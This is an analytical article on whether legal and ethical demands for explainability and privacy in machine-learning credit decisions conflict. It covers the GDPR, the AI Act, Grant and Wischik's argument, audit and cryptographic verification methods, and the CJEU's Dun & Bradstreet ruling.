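# Explainability and privacy in machine learning: when rules demand both, and whether one must be chosen over the other

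## What the rules ask for, and where the two demands can collide

In machine learning, explainability is the ability of a system, or the people who run it, to give reasons for its output that a given audience can understand and use. Privacy here means protecting personal data, which is information about identifiable people. Laws and ethical codes call for both, often in the same document. The two can conflict because organisations build machine-learning models from records about people, and the reasons for a model's output may be traceable to those people.

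*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her current account and is refused by an automated system. Suppose she asks the bank why. Any answer will use her own data, which includes her age, income, balance and whatever else the bank has obtained about her. If she wants to know why a colleague on the same salary got the loan, the answer may also use other applicants' data. A full answer would also use data about people who borrowed years ago and whose loans the bank used to build its system. They have no part in her application and do not know that she is asking.

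In data protection law, the applicant is the data subject, the person the data are about. The bank, which owes her the explanation, is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The bank's data about the colleague and the former borrowers are, from her point of view, third-party data.

### How a bank gets its model

A bank that uses machine learning has a computer derive the rules for granting loans from data instead of writing them by hand. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, explains the procedure with a spam filter. People label old e-mails as spam or not spam, and a computer searches for characteristics that go with each label, such as certain phrases or sender addresses. The labelled e-mails are the training data, and the correlations the computer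 finds make up the model.

For credit, the training data are records of past loans, each with the borrower's details and a label showing whether the borrower repaid. In many methods, the computer starts with a formula containing adjustable numbers, then repeatedly compares the formula's predictions with the labels and changes the numbers to reduce the errors. The result is a function *f* that turns an applicant's details *x* into a score *f(x)*, for instance an estimated probability of repayment. The bank picks a threshold *t* and refuses anyone whose score falls below it.

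The training records shape *f*, even if nothing in *f* looks like a record of anybody. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, sorted applications with a program trained on admission files from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff who made the earlier selections had done so. A rejected candidate could have learned which details on her own form counted against her, but explaining why they did would have required information about other people's files.

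### Kinds of explanation

One way to explain a model's decisions is to use a model that people can read. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, gives the example of a decision tree for credit scoring. The tree is a series of questions, such as whether the balance is under $10,000 and, if so, whether the income is over $60,000. An applicant can follow her own path from the first question to the refusal, so the bank needs no separate method to explain it. But a readable model can still reveal private information. If only one past borrower ended up on a certain branch, the outcome at the end of that branch is that borrower's outcome.

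With more complex models, the bank has to apply an explanation method after the model has produced a score. *Feature attribution* measures how much each input contributed to one output. SHAP, a widely used method, adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players. It starts from the model's average score over a set of background records, fills in the applicant's real details one at a time, and measures how much the score changes each time. These changes depend on the order in which the details are filled in, so SHAP averages over all orders.

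In a made-up example that leaves out age, the average score is 0.80 and the applicant's is 0.55. Filling in her balance first lowers the score to 0.60, and adding her income lowers it to 0.55, so balance contributes −0.20 and income −0.05. In the other order, her income lowers the score to 0.79 and her balance lowers it to 0.55, so income contributes −0.01 and balance −0.24. The averages are −0.22 for balance and −0.03 for income, which together account for the whole gap of 0.25. She learns that her balance accounts for most of the gap, but not what balance would have been enough. The background records are commonly a sample of the training data, so the calculation uses other people's data even though no single record appears in the result.

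A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In the notation above, the bank looks for a point close to the applicant's own details at which the score reaches *t*. In an example from Günther and colleagues, the bank tells the applicant to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She can act on this advice, and it mentions nobody else, but it can still mislead her. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will reach the target in two years, at 34. She would naturally assume that being two years older makes no difference and that $15,000 is at least as good as $14,000. With a complicated model, either assumption may be wrong, and she cannot check. Günther and colleagues propose an "explanation card" on which the bank must state the range within which the advice remains valid.

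An *example-based explanation* shows similar or influential records from the training data. The bank might show the applicant three past borrowers of about her age and income, with balances near $4,000, who all defaulted. The explanation itself then discloses third-party data.

The value of these explanations is disputed. Douglas argues that after-the-fact methods only approximate what a complex model does and are too unreliable for contesting a decision, so the law should limit fully automated decisions to readable models. If he is right, such an explanation would not justify exposing somebody's data. Günther and colleagues accept much of the same criticism but show that, at least for some models, a provider can work out where an explanation holds and tell the user. That seems to weaken the case for a general ban, although it requires a good deal of work from the bank.

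### The GDPR

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, contains both demands. Article 5 requires controllers to process personal data transparently. It also requires them to hold no more data than they need, keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary, and secure it against unauthorised use. The article does not give any of these requirements priority over the others.

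Articles 13 to 15 turn transparency into specific duties. A controller that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 must give the data subject "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for that person. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, and Article 14 when it gets them from elsewhere, such as a credit agency. The controller must normally meet both duties before there is any decision to explain. Article 15(1)(h) requires the same information when a person requests it. This provision matters most to the loan applicant because she can make her request after a refusal. The bank ordinarily has one month to answer.

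Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. That list does not include an explanation, which appears instead in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves. The recital mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the proper safeguards.

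Scholars have argued for years over how much explanation these rules require. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reports readings that range from a very limited right to be informed to a full right to explanation, and *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) also describes the right's extent and enforceability as disputed. In *Case C‑203/22* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union favoured the wider reading of Article 15(1)(h).

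Three provisions of the GDPR protect other people, but they are not fully consistent. Article 15(3) entitles the data subject to a copy of her data, and Article 15(4) provides that this right "shall not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others". As worded, paragraph 4 limits only the copy, not the information about logic in paragraph 1. Recital 63 applies the same limit to the whole right of access and includes trade secrets among the protected interests, but it rules out "a refusal to provide all information to the data subject". *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under the GDPR, notes that guidelines from European data protection authorities likewise do not let controllers cite trade secrets as a ground for refusing information. Under Recital 4, data protection "is not an absolute right" and must be balanced proportionately against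 other fundamental rights.

So the text points to partial disclosure and balancing, but leaves open how much to disclose. No balancing is needed when data are truly anonymous, because the European Union's regulation protects information about an identified or identifiable person, and recital 26 excludes anonymous data. If the bank can describe the three defaulting borrowers so that nobody could reasonably single them out, it may show the applicant those descriptions. Deleting the borrowers' names will often not be enough, since a reader who knows one of them may recognise a rare mix of age, income and balance.

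The regulation also divides the decision among several parties. The bank decides first, and if it declines to act, it must tell the applicant why and inform her that she can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court. Recital 73 also allows Union or national legislatures to restrict access rights in advance, where this is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others.

### The AI Act, and what applies in December 2026

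The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III, its list of sensitive uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the provider, which supplies the system, to make it transparent enough for the deployer, which uses it, to interpret its output and use it properly. The article does not directly give loan applicants any rights.

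Under Article 86 of the AI Act, as given in the Commission's consolidated text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), a person may demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of an Annex III system, significantly affects the person, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right can also apply in the many banks where an employee looks at the score and signs. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that people in that position may simply rubber-stamp the computer's advice.

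Article 86 applies only where other Union law does not already provide the right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever an explanation is available under the GDPR. BEUC also wants explanations to be detailed enough for consumers to spot infringements, including the use of biased data. A consumer cannot easily check for bias without learning something about the people in the training data, so a more detailed explanation is more likely to involve third-party data. Article 86 has no counterpart to Article 15(4) of the GDPR, but it is subject to exceptions in other Union or national law, and the GDPR still protects the third parties.

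The GDPR provisions already apply, in their 2016 wording. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a proposal to amend that regulation was still going through the legislature in July 2026. Article 13 of the AI Act does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

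Article 86 belongs to Chapter IX, which the postponement does not cover. An older page, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, and *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), confirms that the amendment did not change the Act's general starting date. The right therefore already exists on paper, but it may cover very little, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Also, under the amended Article 111(2), operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before Chapter III's date of application come under the Act only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this leaves the bank's present model outside Article 86 for now, and possibly for as long as the bank does not redesign it. Courts might read the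 provisions differently. Until they do, an applicant refused in December 2026 has a stronger claim under the GDPR, or under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has similar wording on automated credit assessments and which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

In the United States, the two demands come from separate statutes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act govern the notices lenders send to applicants they refuse, while the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the health insurance law of 1996, governs medical records.

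### Two ethical codes

Ethical codes pair the two values more visibly than the statutes do. The AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, include privacy among the values that those who build and run AI should respect. A separate principle on transparency and explainability calls for plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output, where feasible and useful, so that the people affected can understand the output.

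The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), from an expert group appointed by the European Commission, set seven requirements. One is privacy and data governance, and another is transparency, which includes explainability. The group recognised that its requirements can conflict and wanted those responsible to acknowledge trade-offs openly and document them. For explainability, however, it singled out the trade-off with accuracy. Neither code has a rule for cases where one person's explanation depends on another person's data.

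### Two directions of conflict

An explanation can leak data, most obviously when it uses real borrowers as examples. Attributions and counterfactuals name nobody, but the bank computes them from a model fitted to particular people's data, so somebody who gathers enough of them may be able to infer facts about those people. One form of attack is membership inference, in which an attacker works out from a model's outputs or explanations whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This can be harmful even when the attacker learns nothing else. If a lender built a model only from customers in arrears, anyone who knows that a man's record was in the training data also knows that he fell behind on his payments. This problem arises when someone asks for an explanation, and the bank still has some choice in how to respond. It can switch from examples to a counterfactual, round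 the figures, or describe a typical borrower instead of a real one.

Privacy protections can also spoil an explanation. Differential privacy adds noise to guarantee mathematically that a result hardly depends on any one person's record. If the bank trains its model this way, an attribution or counterfactual may partly reflect the noise. The applicant might hear that she needs $14,000 when a second training run on the same records would have produced $11,000. Deleting old loan files, as Article 5 of the GDPR may require, also leaves the bank with no past borrowers to show her as examples. In these cases, the engineers and managers who build the system choose between privacy and explanation, perhaps years before she applies, and she is unlikely to find out that they did.

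Rules that demand both explainability and privacy force a trade-off only where even the best available method cannot provide more of one without giving up some of the other. A bank that withholds all reasons because it says its training data are confidential has chosen a poor method, or found an excuse, if a counterfactual about the applicant's own balance would have served her. But if she suspects that the bank treated her worse than people like her, a figure about her own balance will not settle the matter, and she may need those people's data.

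One view is that designers, courts and lawmakers must consciously decide, in each context, whether explainability or privacy comes first. This assumes that one of them has to give way. Is that still true once people have tried the available methods? Where it is, should the decision fall to the engineers who train the model, the bank that answers the letter, a court or the legislature?

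## The argument that the law cannot have both: Grant and Wischik, 2020

If a bank could always explain its decision fully without exposing anyone, nobody would have to choose. Grant and Wischik (2020), in *Show Us the Data*, doubt that it can once a dispute reaches court. Thomas Grant is an international lawyer and Damon Wischik a computer scientist, both at Cambridge when they wrote, and their article focuses on the GDPR. Its introduction states the conclusion bluntly: "you can have privacy, or you can have explainability, but you cannot have both." Elsewhere they write, more cautiously, that it is "far from obvious" that one can have both. Their argument has four premises:

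1. The data that trained a model explain its output, and its code does not.
2. A claimant who sues wants proof that the controller's explanation is true.
3. Nobody can prove this without showing the training data.
4. Showing the training data breaches the privacy of the people they describe.

The first premise is meant to persuade lawyers that an expert cannot explain every automated decision by reading the source code. Reading the code is enough for a program that sorts a list, but in machine learning the same code produces different models from different records, so the code alone does not determine an applicant's score. The score also depends on numbers the computer adjusted during training. There may be millions of them, and Grant and Wischik think listing them would do little to explain a refusal, just as a map of neurons does little to explain justice.

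Grant and Wischik give the example of a graph with income on one axis and the profit from each past customer on the other. Training fits a curve to the points, and the curve's height at a new customer's income is the predicted profit. In their view, the only sensible explanation is that several past customers had similar incomes and that the prediction is close to the average profit from those customers. A complete explanation might include those customers' records.

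Grant and Wischik also cite Alexander Wissner-Gross's list of well-known advances in AI. On average, the advances came about eighteen years after somebody proposed the algorithm, but less than three years after a suitable dataset became available. This suggests that data limit what machine learning can do, but it has little bearing on how to explain one refusal.

The second premise comes from a contrast between compliance and litigation. A compliance department works in advance and for the general case, so reasonable precautions may be enough. In a lawsuit, one person challenges a decision the bank has already made, and the bank, as the defendant, cannot decide whether its own explanation is adequate. A customer who trusts the bank may accept a general explanation, but one who suspects sex discrimination will not, and her lawyer has strong reason to keep asking until the bank discloses the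 records.

### Guidance and challenge

Grant and Wischik illustrate what people want from an explanation with the case of four Uber drivers who threatened action under Article 15 of the GDPR. The drivers wanted to know how Uber profiled them, with labels such as "missed eta", how it used their data to assign trips, and which trips had earned them which ratings. A driver could use the answers as guidance on how to change his work and get better trips, or to challenge how Uber had treated him. Explanations can also help assure the public that a system is fair, but Grant and Wischik leave that use aside as a matter for compliance.

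Guiding an applicant does not require disclosing training records. In one thought experiment, an algorithm refuses a woman a licence to run a fish and chip shop, for reasons that have as little to do with her as the price of fish futures. If she learns that the result is practically random and that one application in four succeeds, she may as well apply again, but if the chance is 0.001%, there is little point. Either figure would help her decide without disclosing anything about another applicant.

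A person may challenge a decision because of a technical error, such as a mistyped income; because it had a discriminatory basis, such as sex or ethnic origin; or because the model is lawful but poor, like a mortgage system that ignores the size of the loan. For a typing error, the claimant's own file may be enough, but Grant and Wischik think she will need data about other people for the other two grounds. In terms of the graph, someone who wants guidance asks what shape the curve has, while someone who challenges a decision asks why the curve has that height at her income. Grant and Wischik see only one possible answer to the second question: "because of related points in the training dataset."

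This is also Grant and Wischik's reply to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which recommended counterfactuals partly to help people contest decisions. They accept that a counterfactual can help to expose a technical error but doubt that it can expose discrimination. The loan applicant may be told truthfully that a balance of $14,000 would have got her the loan, but she still does not know whether a man with $4,000 would have been refused.

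In practice the two uses overlap. The drivers did not know whether they had a grievance until they saw how the system worked. Someone who begins by asking for guidance may end up with a claim.

### The defences a bank might try

Grant and Wischik expect a controller to raise five defences, and they think that each will probably fail.

The bank may first argue that an employee took part, so the decision was not solely automated and the duty to explain does not apply. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require more than token involvement. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The claimant will answer that the employee saw the model's score, and that nobody can judge the score without the training data. The bank might overcome this objection by having a second employee reconsider the application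 without knowing the score. But it would have to keep a separate staff to do this, and the claimant could complain that it had given her a cruder process that drew on far fewer cases.

Next, the bank may offer a general account of how it designed and tested its system. Some computer scientists, including Joshua Kroll, prefer such accounts. Kroll warns that technical explanations of single outputs can turn into "just-so" stories. Grant and Wischik reply that recital 71 of the GDPR refers to an explanation of "the decision reached", which here means the bank's refusal of this applicant.

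Following official guidelines will not settle the matter either, because a regulator can limit its own enforcement but cannot tell a court how to decide a private claim. Regulators therefore qualify their advice. The British data protection authority, for example, advised that a church was "unlikely" to break the law by naming sick parishioners in its Christmas prayers if they might reasonably expect and welcome it. One Cambridge parish, following its insurer, stopped printing the names of the sick without their written consent.

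The bank's fourth defence is that it has already explained this decision. The claimant will say that an explanation must at least be true, and that she cannot check whether this one is without the records. The bank's last defence is that anything further would take disproportionate effort, an exception mentioned in recital 62. Grant and Wischik reject this defence on principle, because "an explanation is valid or it is not".

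This last reply seems too quick. Although an explanation is either true or false, the evidence for it can be stronger or weaker, and civil courts routinely decide facts without certainty. Proportionality also covers more than the controller's effort. Recital 63 and Article 15(4) of the GDPR, described in the previous section, protect the rights of others when somebody asks for access. Grant and Wischik discuss neither provision, although both bear directly on a demand for other people's records.

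### Anonymised records, data rooms and judges

Removing the borrowers' names looks like an obvious compromise. Grant and Wischik have a technical objection to it and a legal one.

The technical objection is that people can often undo anonymisation. In 2006 Netflix released film ratings by about half a million subscribers, without their names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2007 that someone who knew a little about a subscriber's viewing could very probably find that subscriber's record and read the rest of it. They identified some subscribers by comparing the release with ratings on a public film website. A combination of ratings can identify a person, and so can a borrower's financial details. Researchers hope that differential privacy will work better.

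The legal objection would apply even if anonymisation worked perfectly. The claimant alleges that something in the data is wrong, and the defendant proposes to obscure part of the data. Grant and Wischik compare this with the anonymous juries that some American courts use in cases of terrorism or organised crime. Parties normally learn jurors' names, addresses and occupations so they can look for prejudice and object. If they do not know who a juror is, the right to object is of little use, and appellate courts in some states have overturned verdicts for this reason.

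The comparison fits some claims much better than others. A lawyer needs a juror's name to investigate them. A claimant who alleges sex discrimination needs to know the sex, finances and repayment record of each borrower in the training data, but she would learn nothing more about bias from their names. Names would help if she suspected that the bank had invented or altered records, because somebody would then have to trace the records back to real loans. So anonymised records can be good evidence of what the data contain even when they are poor evidence that the data are genuine. The Netflix problem remains in both cases, because the columns she needs are often the ones that identify people.

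Grant and Wischik find restricted inspection more promising. A judge could review the data in private, or experts could examine them in a data room, a secure facility that companies use to show confidential assets to possible investors. The European Commission has let outside lawyers see confidential documents this way. Grant and Wischik still have doubts, because a training set may contain records about many people, who have not necessarily agreed to let judges or assessors read them.

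But consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data in Article 6 of the GDPR, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which Grant and Wischik quote, allows interference with private life to protect the rights of others. Cases in their own footnotes suggest that courts can manage such conflicts. In *Bavarian Lager* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld the European Commission's refusal to name the people who attended a meeting about a beer company's complaint. In 2019, one federal court in California ordered a company to produce emails despite its objection under the GDPR, and another granted a protective order partly on GDPR grounds. None of these cases involved a training set, but in them judges allowed some personal data to be withheld, ordered the release of other data and attached conditions. The premise that disclosure breaches privacy is therefore too simple,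 because whether it does depends largely on who sees the data and under what restrictions.

### Whether a challenge needs the training records

The first premise is less general than the graph makes it look. A bank that predicts profit by averaging similar customers can say little to explain a prediction except who those customers were. But if it fits a straight line, so that predicted profit rises by $20 for every extra $1,000 of income, the slope is a good explanation. A path through a decision tree is also a good explanation. In most methods, the training records affect an applicant's score *f(x)* only through the numbers that training produced, so anyone who has those numbers can compute the score of any applicant, real or imaginary, without the records.

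This matters for claims of discrimination. If sex is one of the inputs, an expert with access to the model can change "female" to "male" in the claimant's file and compare the two scores. If they differ, her sex affected the score, regardless of what the training data look like. If sex is not an input, the model may still rely on a stand-in such as part-time work, and the expert will have to compare refusal rates for women and men in similar financial positions. That takes data about other people, but data about recent applicants are enough, and the claimant may need to see only the totals.

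The training records matter more when the complaint is about how the controller gathered or labelled them. A woman rejected by the British medical school would have needed the old admission files to trace the fault to earlier selections by staff, but she might have won her case just by showing that the program marked women down.

### Checking without disclosure

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines mathematically whether the claimant could test the bank's explanation herself by collecting other people's decisions. In its framework, an explanation is a region *R* around the applicant's details and a simple rule *g* that should agree with the model *f* inside that region. An auditor receives a random sample of people, with the model's decision and explanation for each, and estimates how often *g* and *f* disagree.

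To do this she needs other people who fall inside *R*. If the region covers one applicant in a million, a sample of 100,000 will contain nobody else in the region about nine times in ten. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that auditors need more data as the regions shrink, and note that the regions are often exponentially small when there are many inputs. They conclude that groups of users can never audit such explanations in typical high-dimensional settings, even if a campaigning organisation coordinates them.

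This supports Grant and Wischik in one respect, since a claimant who has only decisions and explanations cannot be expected to trust them. But the auditor in this framework does not choose which applicants to ask about, whereas an expert with free access to the model could invent hundreds of applicants who differ slightly from the claimant and look at all their scores. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest an outside auditor with access to the model or even to the training data. Their definitions also leave out SHAP, the attribution method from the previous section.

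For some simple models, an auditor needs few questions. *XAudit* (2022) reports that counterfactuals are extremely helpful for finding out which inputs a model is sensitive to. Geometry explains why this should be so for a linear model, which refuses an applicant with details *x* when *w·x + b* is below zero. The nearest point at which the decision changes is

*x′ = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w*.

The change from *x* to *x′* is a multiple of *w*, the list of weights, so the auditor can tell from one such counterfactual how much each input counts relative to the others.

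The invented applicants are a form of synthetic data, artificial records that stand in for real ones. Synthetic records work well for probing a model. LIME, a widely used explanation method, generates random synthetic records near the applicant's, obtains the model's decision on each and fits a simple linear rule to the results. Such records are much less useful as evidence about the training data. A court learns little about whether the bank mislabelled women's loans from records that the bank invented.

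Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to LIME. The bank first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. Each applicant then receives a decision, an explanation and a proof that the bank computed the explanation correctly with the committed weights. In tests on three datasets, two of them about credit, generating a proof with standard LIME took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The tests used tiny neural networks, with two layers of 16 units.

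With such a proof, the bank can no longer use one model to decide and another to explain. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it could still train its model to give innocuous explanations for biased decisions, and they suggest proofs of training as the remedy. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, a method popular in finance that combines many decision trees. The bank commits to a dataset and proves that it obtained the model by running a published training procedure on that dataset, without revealing the data or the model. The procedure must use a modified form of arithmetic, but its accuracy stayed within 1% of standard XGBoost.

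*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how an auditor might go further and have the provider compute any function of the hidden records and prove the answer correct. A court could ask what share of the women in the data have a default label without seeing any woman's file. The technique still requires a lot of computation. According to the same paper, even the most efficient general-purpose systems cannot handle model training without substantial optimisation, and few publications address this problem.

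So it is possible to prove something about records without showing them, and the third premise is false as a general statement. A narrower version is true, because checking that the records are accurate still requires someone to see some of them. A bank that recorded false defaults for women could correctly prove that it had trained its model on those records. To catch it, somebody would have to compare the committed data with the original loan files. An independent expert under a duty of secrecy could do this for a random sample, which would expose some borrowers to the expert but not to the claimant. Grant and Wischik would presumably answer that the claimant will not accept the expert's word. They rightly insist that the bank is not the judge of its own explanation, but the claimant is not the judge of it either, so she does not have to accept the expert's word.

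### Later work and other settings

Direct replies to the article are hard to find. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the technical literature, describes the same conflict in similar terms and also states that anonymisation cannot always protect privacy. It adds a legal difficulty, that people may have a right to have their data deleted. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) had already considered whether the conflict is inevitable. It expressed optimism that explanations could be found that respect privacy, though they would probably be of lower quality.

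The two demands do not contradict each other as such. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (2025) shows this with a formal model of an auction. If Bidder 1 can see every bid, the system meets the explainability requirement but violates the privacy requirement that Bidder 1 must never know whether Bidder 2 is bidding. If Bidder 1 sees no bids, the system protects Bidder 2's privacy but leaves Bidder 1 without an explanation. A third design satisfies both requirements by sending everyone a signal when the first bid arrives, without showing who made the highest bid. The example shows that a designer can sometimes meet both requirements by disclosing less, but it does not answer Grant and Wischik on machine learning, because the auction follows fixed rules and has no training data.

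Their argument is also weaker outside adversarial trials. They acknowledge that it applies particularly to common-law systems, where the parties drive the inquiry, although they add that no system is purely inquisitorial. Most courts that apply the GDPR are in civil-law countries, where litigants generally have less power to make an opponent hand over evidence. Many disputes also never reach a court. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) argue that individual rights have long overburdened the average person, and that more information about a system may give only the illusion of a remedy. They want more attention to other forms of oversight, including impact assessments and agencies that act for users.

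Legal experts may not see other borrowers' privacy as the main difficulty. In *The explanation dialogues*, some legal experts discussed a bank's explanations, and the two central trade-offs were between detail and comprehensibility, and between the interests of the bank and those of its client. The second trade-off supports the premise that claimants and controllers distrust each other. But this distrust does not mean the client must receive the records herself, because a supervisory authority can inspect them and report what it finds. The Court of Justice later took a similar approach to disputed third-party data, requiring the controller to submit the data to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

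## Credit scores in court: Dun & Bradstreet Austria and SCHUFA

A mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. The customer, identified in court papers only as CK, wanted to know why, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, Case C‑203/22) covers what a company has to explain and what it has to do if it thinks the explanation contains other people's data.

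CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret allowed it to withhold anything beyond what it had already told her. The information it had given her included a score and a statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information was not enough, because it did not show CK how the company had forecast her behaviour.

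The ruling became final, but CK still had no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, concluded that the company had complied, although the company had sent her nothing new. CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court had to decide exactly what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

The court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least the following:

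- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company had given her for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value (everyone aged 30 to 34 might get the same points, for example).

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's score, so that CK could check the answer.

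An invented example shows why such a list would help. Suppose a score is the sum of points for age, address, sex and past payment problems. CK can check whether her own points add up to her score, but a dishonest company could have chosen the points afterwards to match, because many sets of four numbers have the same sum. If she also had the details and scores of 300 other people, made-up points would have to reproduce all 301 scores and would almost certainly fail.

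The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, including her score, suggested her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

But a check of this kind uses data about other people who went through the same profiling. In question 3(b), the Vienna court asked the CJEU what to do if the company's information "can only be verified if third-party data protected by the GDPR" are also given to the applicant. It suggested that the company might show those data only to the authority or the court, which would then do the check. The Vienna court called this a "black box", a term that in machine learning usually means a model whose workings nobody can read. Grant and Wischik had predicted that courts would face demands for training data. The Vienna request was similar, but it concerned people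 the company had scored, not people whose records it had used to build a model.

### What the company has to explain

The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the ruling that CK was trying to enforce. It held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The controller must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used their data to reach a result such as a credit profile.

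The article does not use the word "explanation", but the Court derived a right to one in three steps. It began with the word "meaningful", which is rendered as "useful" in the Dutch version, "relevant" in the Romanian and "significant" in the Spanish. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. It then added the general duty in Article 12 to communicate intelligibly. Finally, it considered the purpose of the information, which is to help people use their right under Article 22(3) to contest an automated decision. They cannot do this properly if they do not understand the reasons for the decision.

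The ruling weighs against part of the expert's list. A controller does not meet its duty by providing a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also may not use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such a statement is close to a counterfactual explanation and uses only CK's own data.

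The Court also dealt with the two contradictory accounts of CK's finances. If the company had failed to give her the profile it actually used, she could demand that profile as her own personal data. She could also demand an explanation of why the actual result differed from the "equal weighting" result she had received.

The CJEU was less helpful on whether CK could check that an explanation was true. The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the applicant can tell that the decision rested on it. Otherwise, it feared, controllers could give false information and the right to an explanation would be worthless. The CJEU pointed to CK's right to see her own data and check that they were correct, but did not say she must be able to test the company's account of its method. Since the company has to explain what it "actually applied", a false explanation breaks the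 law, but CK may be unable to detect one. The Court neither granted the six-month list nor ruled it out.

So it is not clear that explainability and privacy conflicted in CK's case. She could have had a useful explanation without seeing anyone else's data. Other people's data became relevant only because she had reason not to believe what the company told her.

### How disputed data reach a judge

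The CJEU ruled that a controller must give the information it owes an applicant to the supervisory authority or the court if it believes that information contains third-party data or trade secrets. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

The Court took this from its own case law on evidence. *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023) arose from a Swedish dispute over how many hours a builder's workers had spent on a site. The client asked for the electronic staff register, which existed mainly for tax inspections and held personal data about workers who had no part in the dispute. The CJEU ruled that a judge may ask to see such data first, to weigh the interests with full knowledge of the facts. The judge may then disclose all or some of the data to the other side, but only as far as is necessary for an effective remedy and a fair trial.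 In CK's case, the Court said this reasoning could be "fully transposed" to requests for an explanation. It also went further than in the Swedish case, where the judge could choose whether to ask for the data, by ruling that a controller that wants to withhold part of an explanation must hand the material over.

Under another 2023 judgment, on the right to a copy of one's data, decision-makers should, wherever possible, choose a way of communicating the data that does not infringe other people's rights. If a table without names would serve the applicant as well as one with names, she gets the one without names, and nobody has to decide whose right is stronger.

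The judgment also extends the balancing in Article 15(4) to explanations, although the provision as worded limits only the right to a copy. Third parties' interests therefore get some protection, but they do not automatically take priority and should not lead to a complete refusal.

The ruling also limits national legislatures. Austrian law excluded access, as a general rule, where it would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because EU law requires case-by-case balancing and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. The Court's reasoning seems to apply equally to a rule that privacy always outweighs explanation. National law may still restrict access within the GDPR's limits.

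In some respects the procedure suits privacy well. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a supervisory authority can already obtain any personal data it needs for its work, and Article 54 binds its staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave. If the loan applicant from the first section suspects that her bank treats women worse, the authority could compare the bank's results for men and women and give her only the totals, so only a few officials would receive the borrowers' files.

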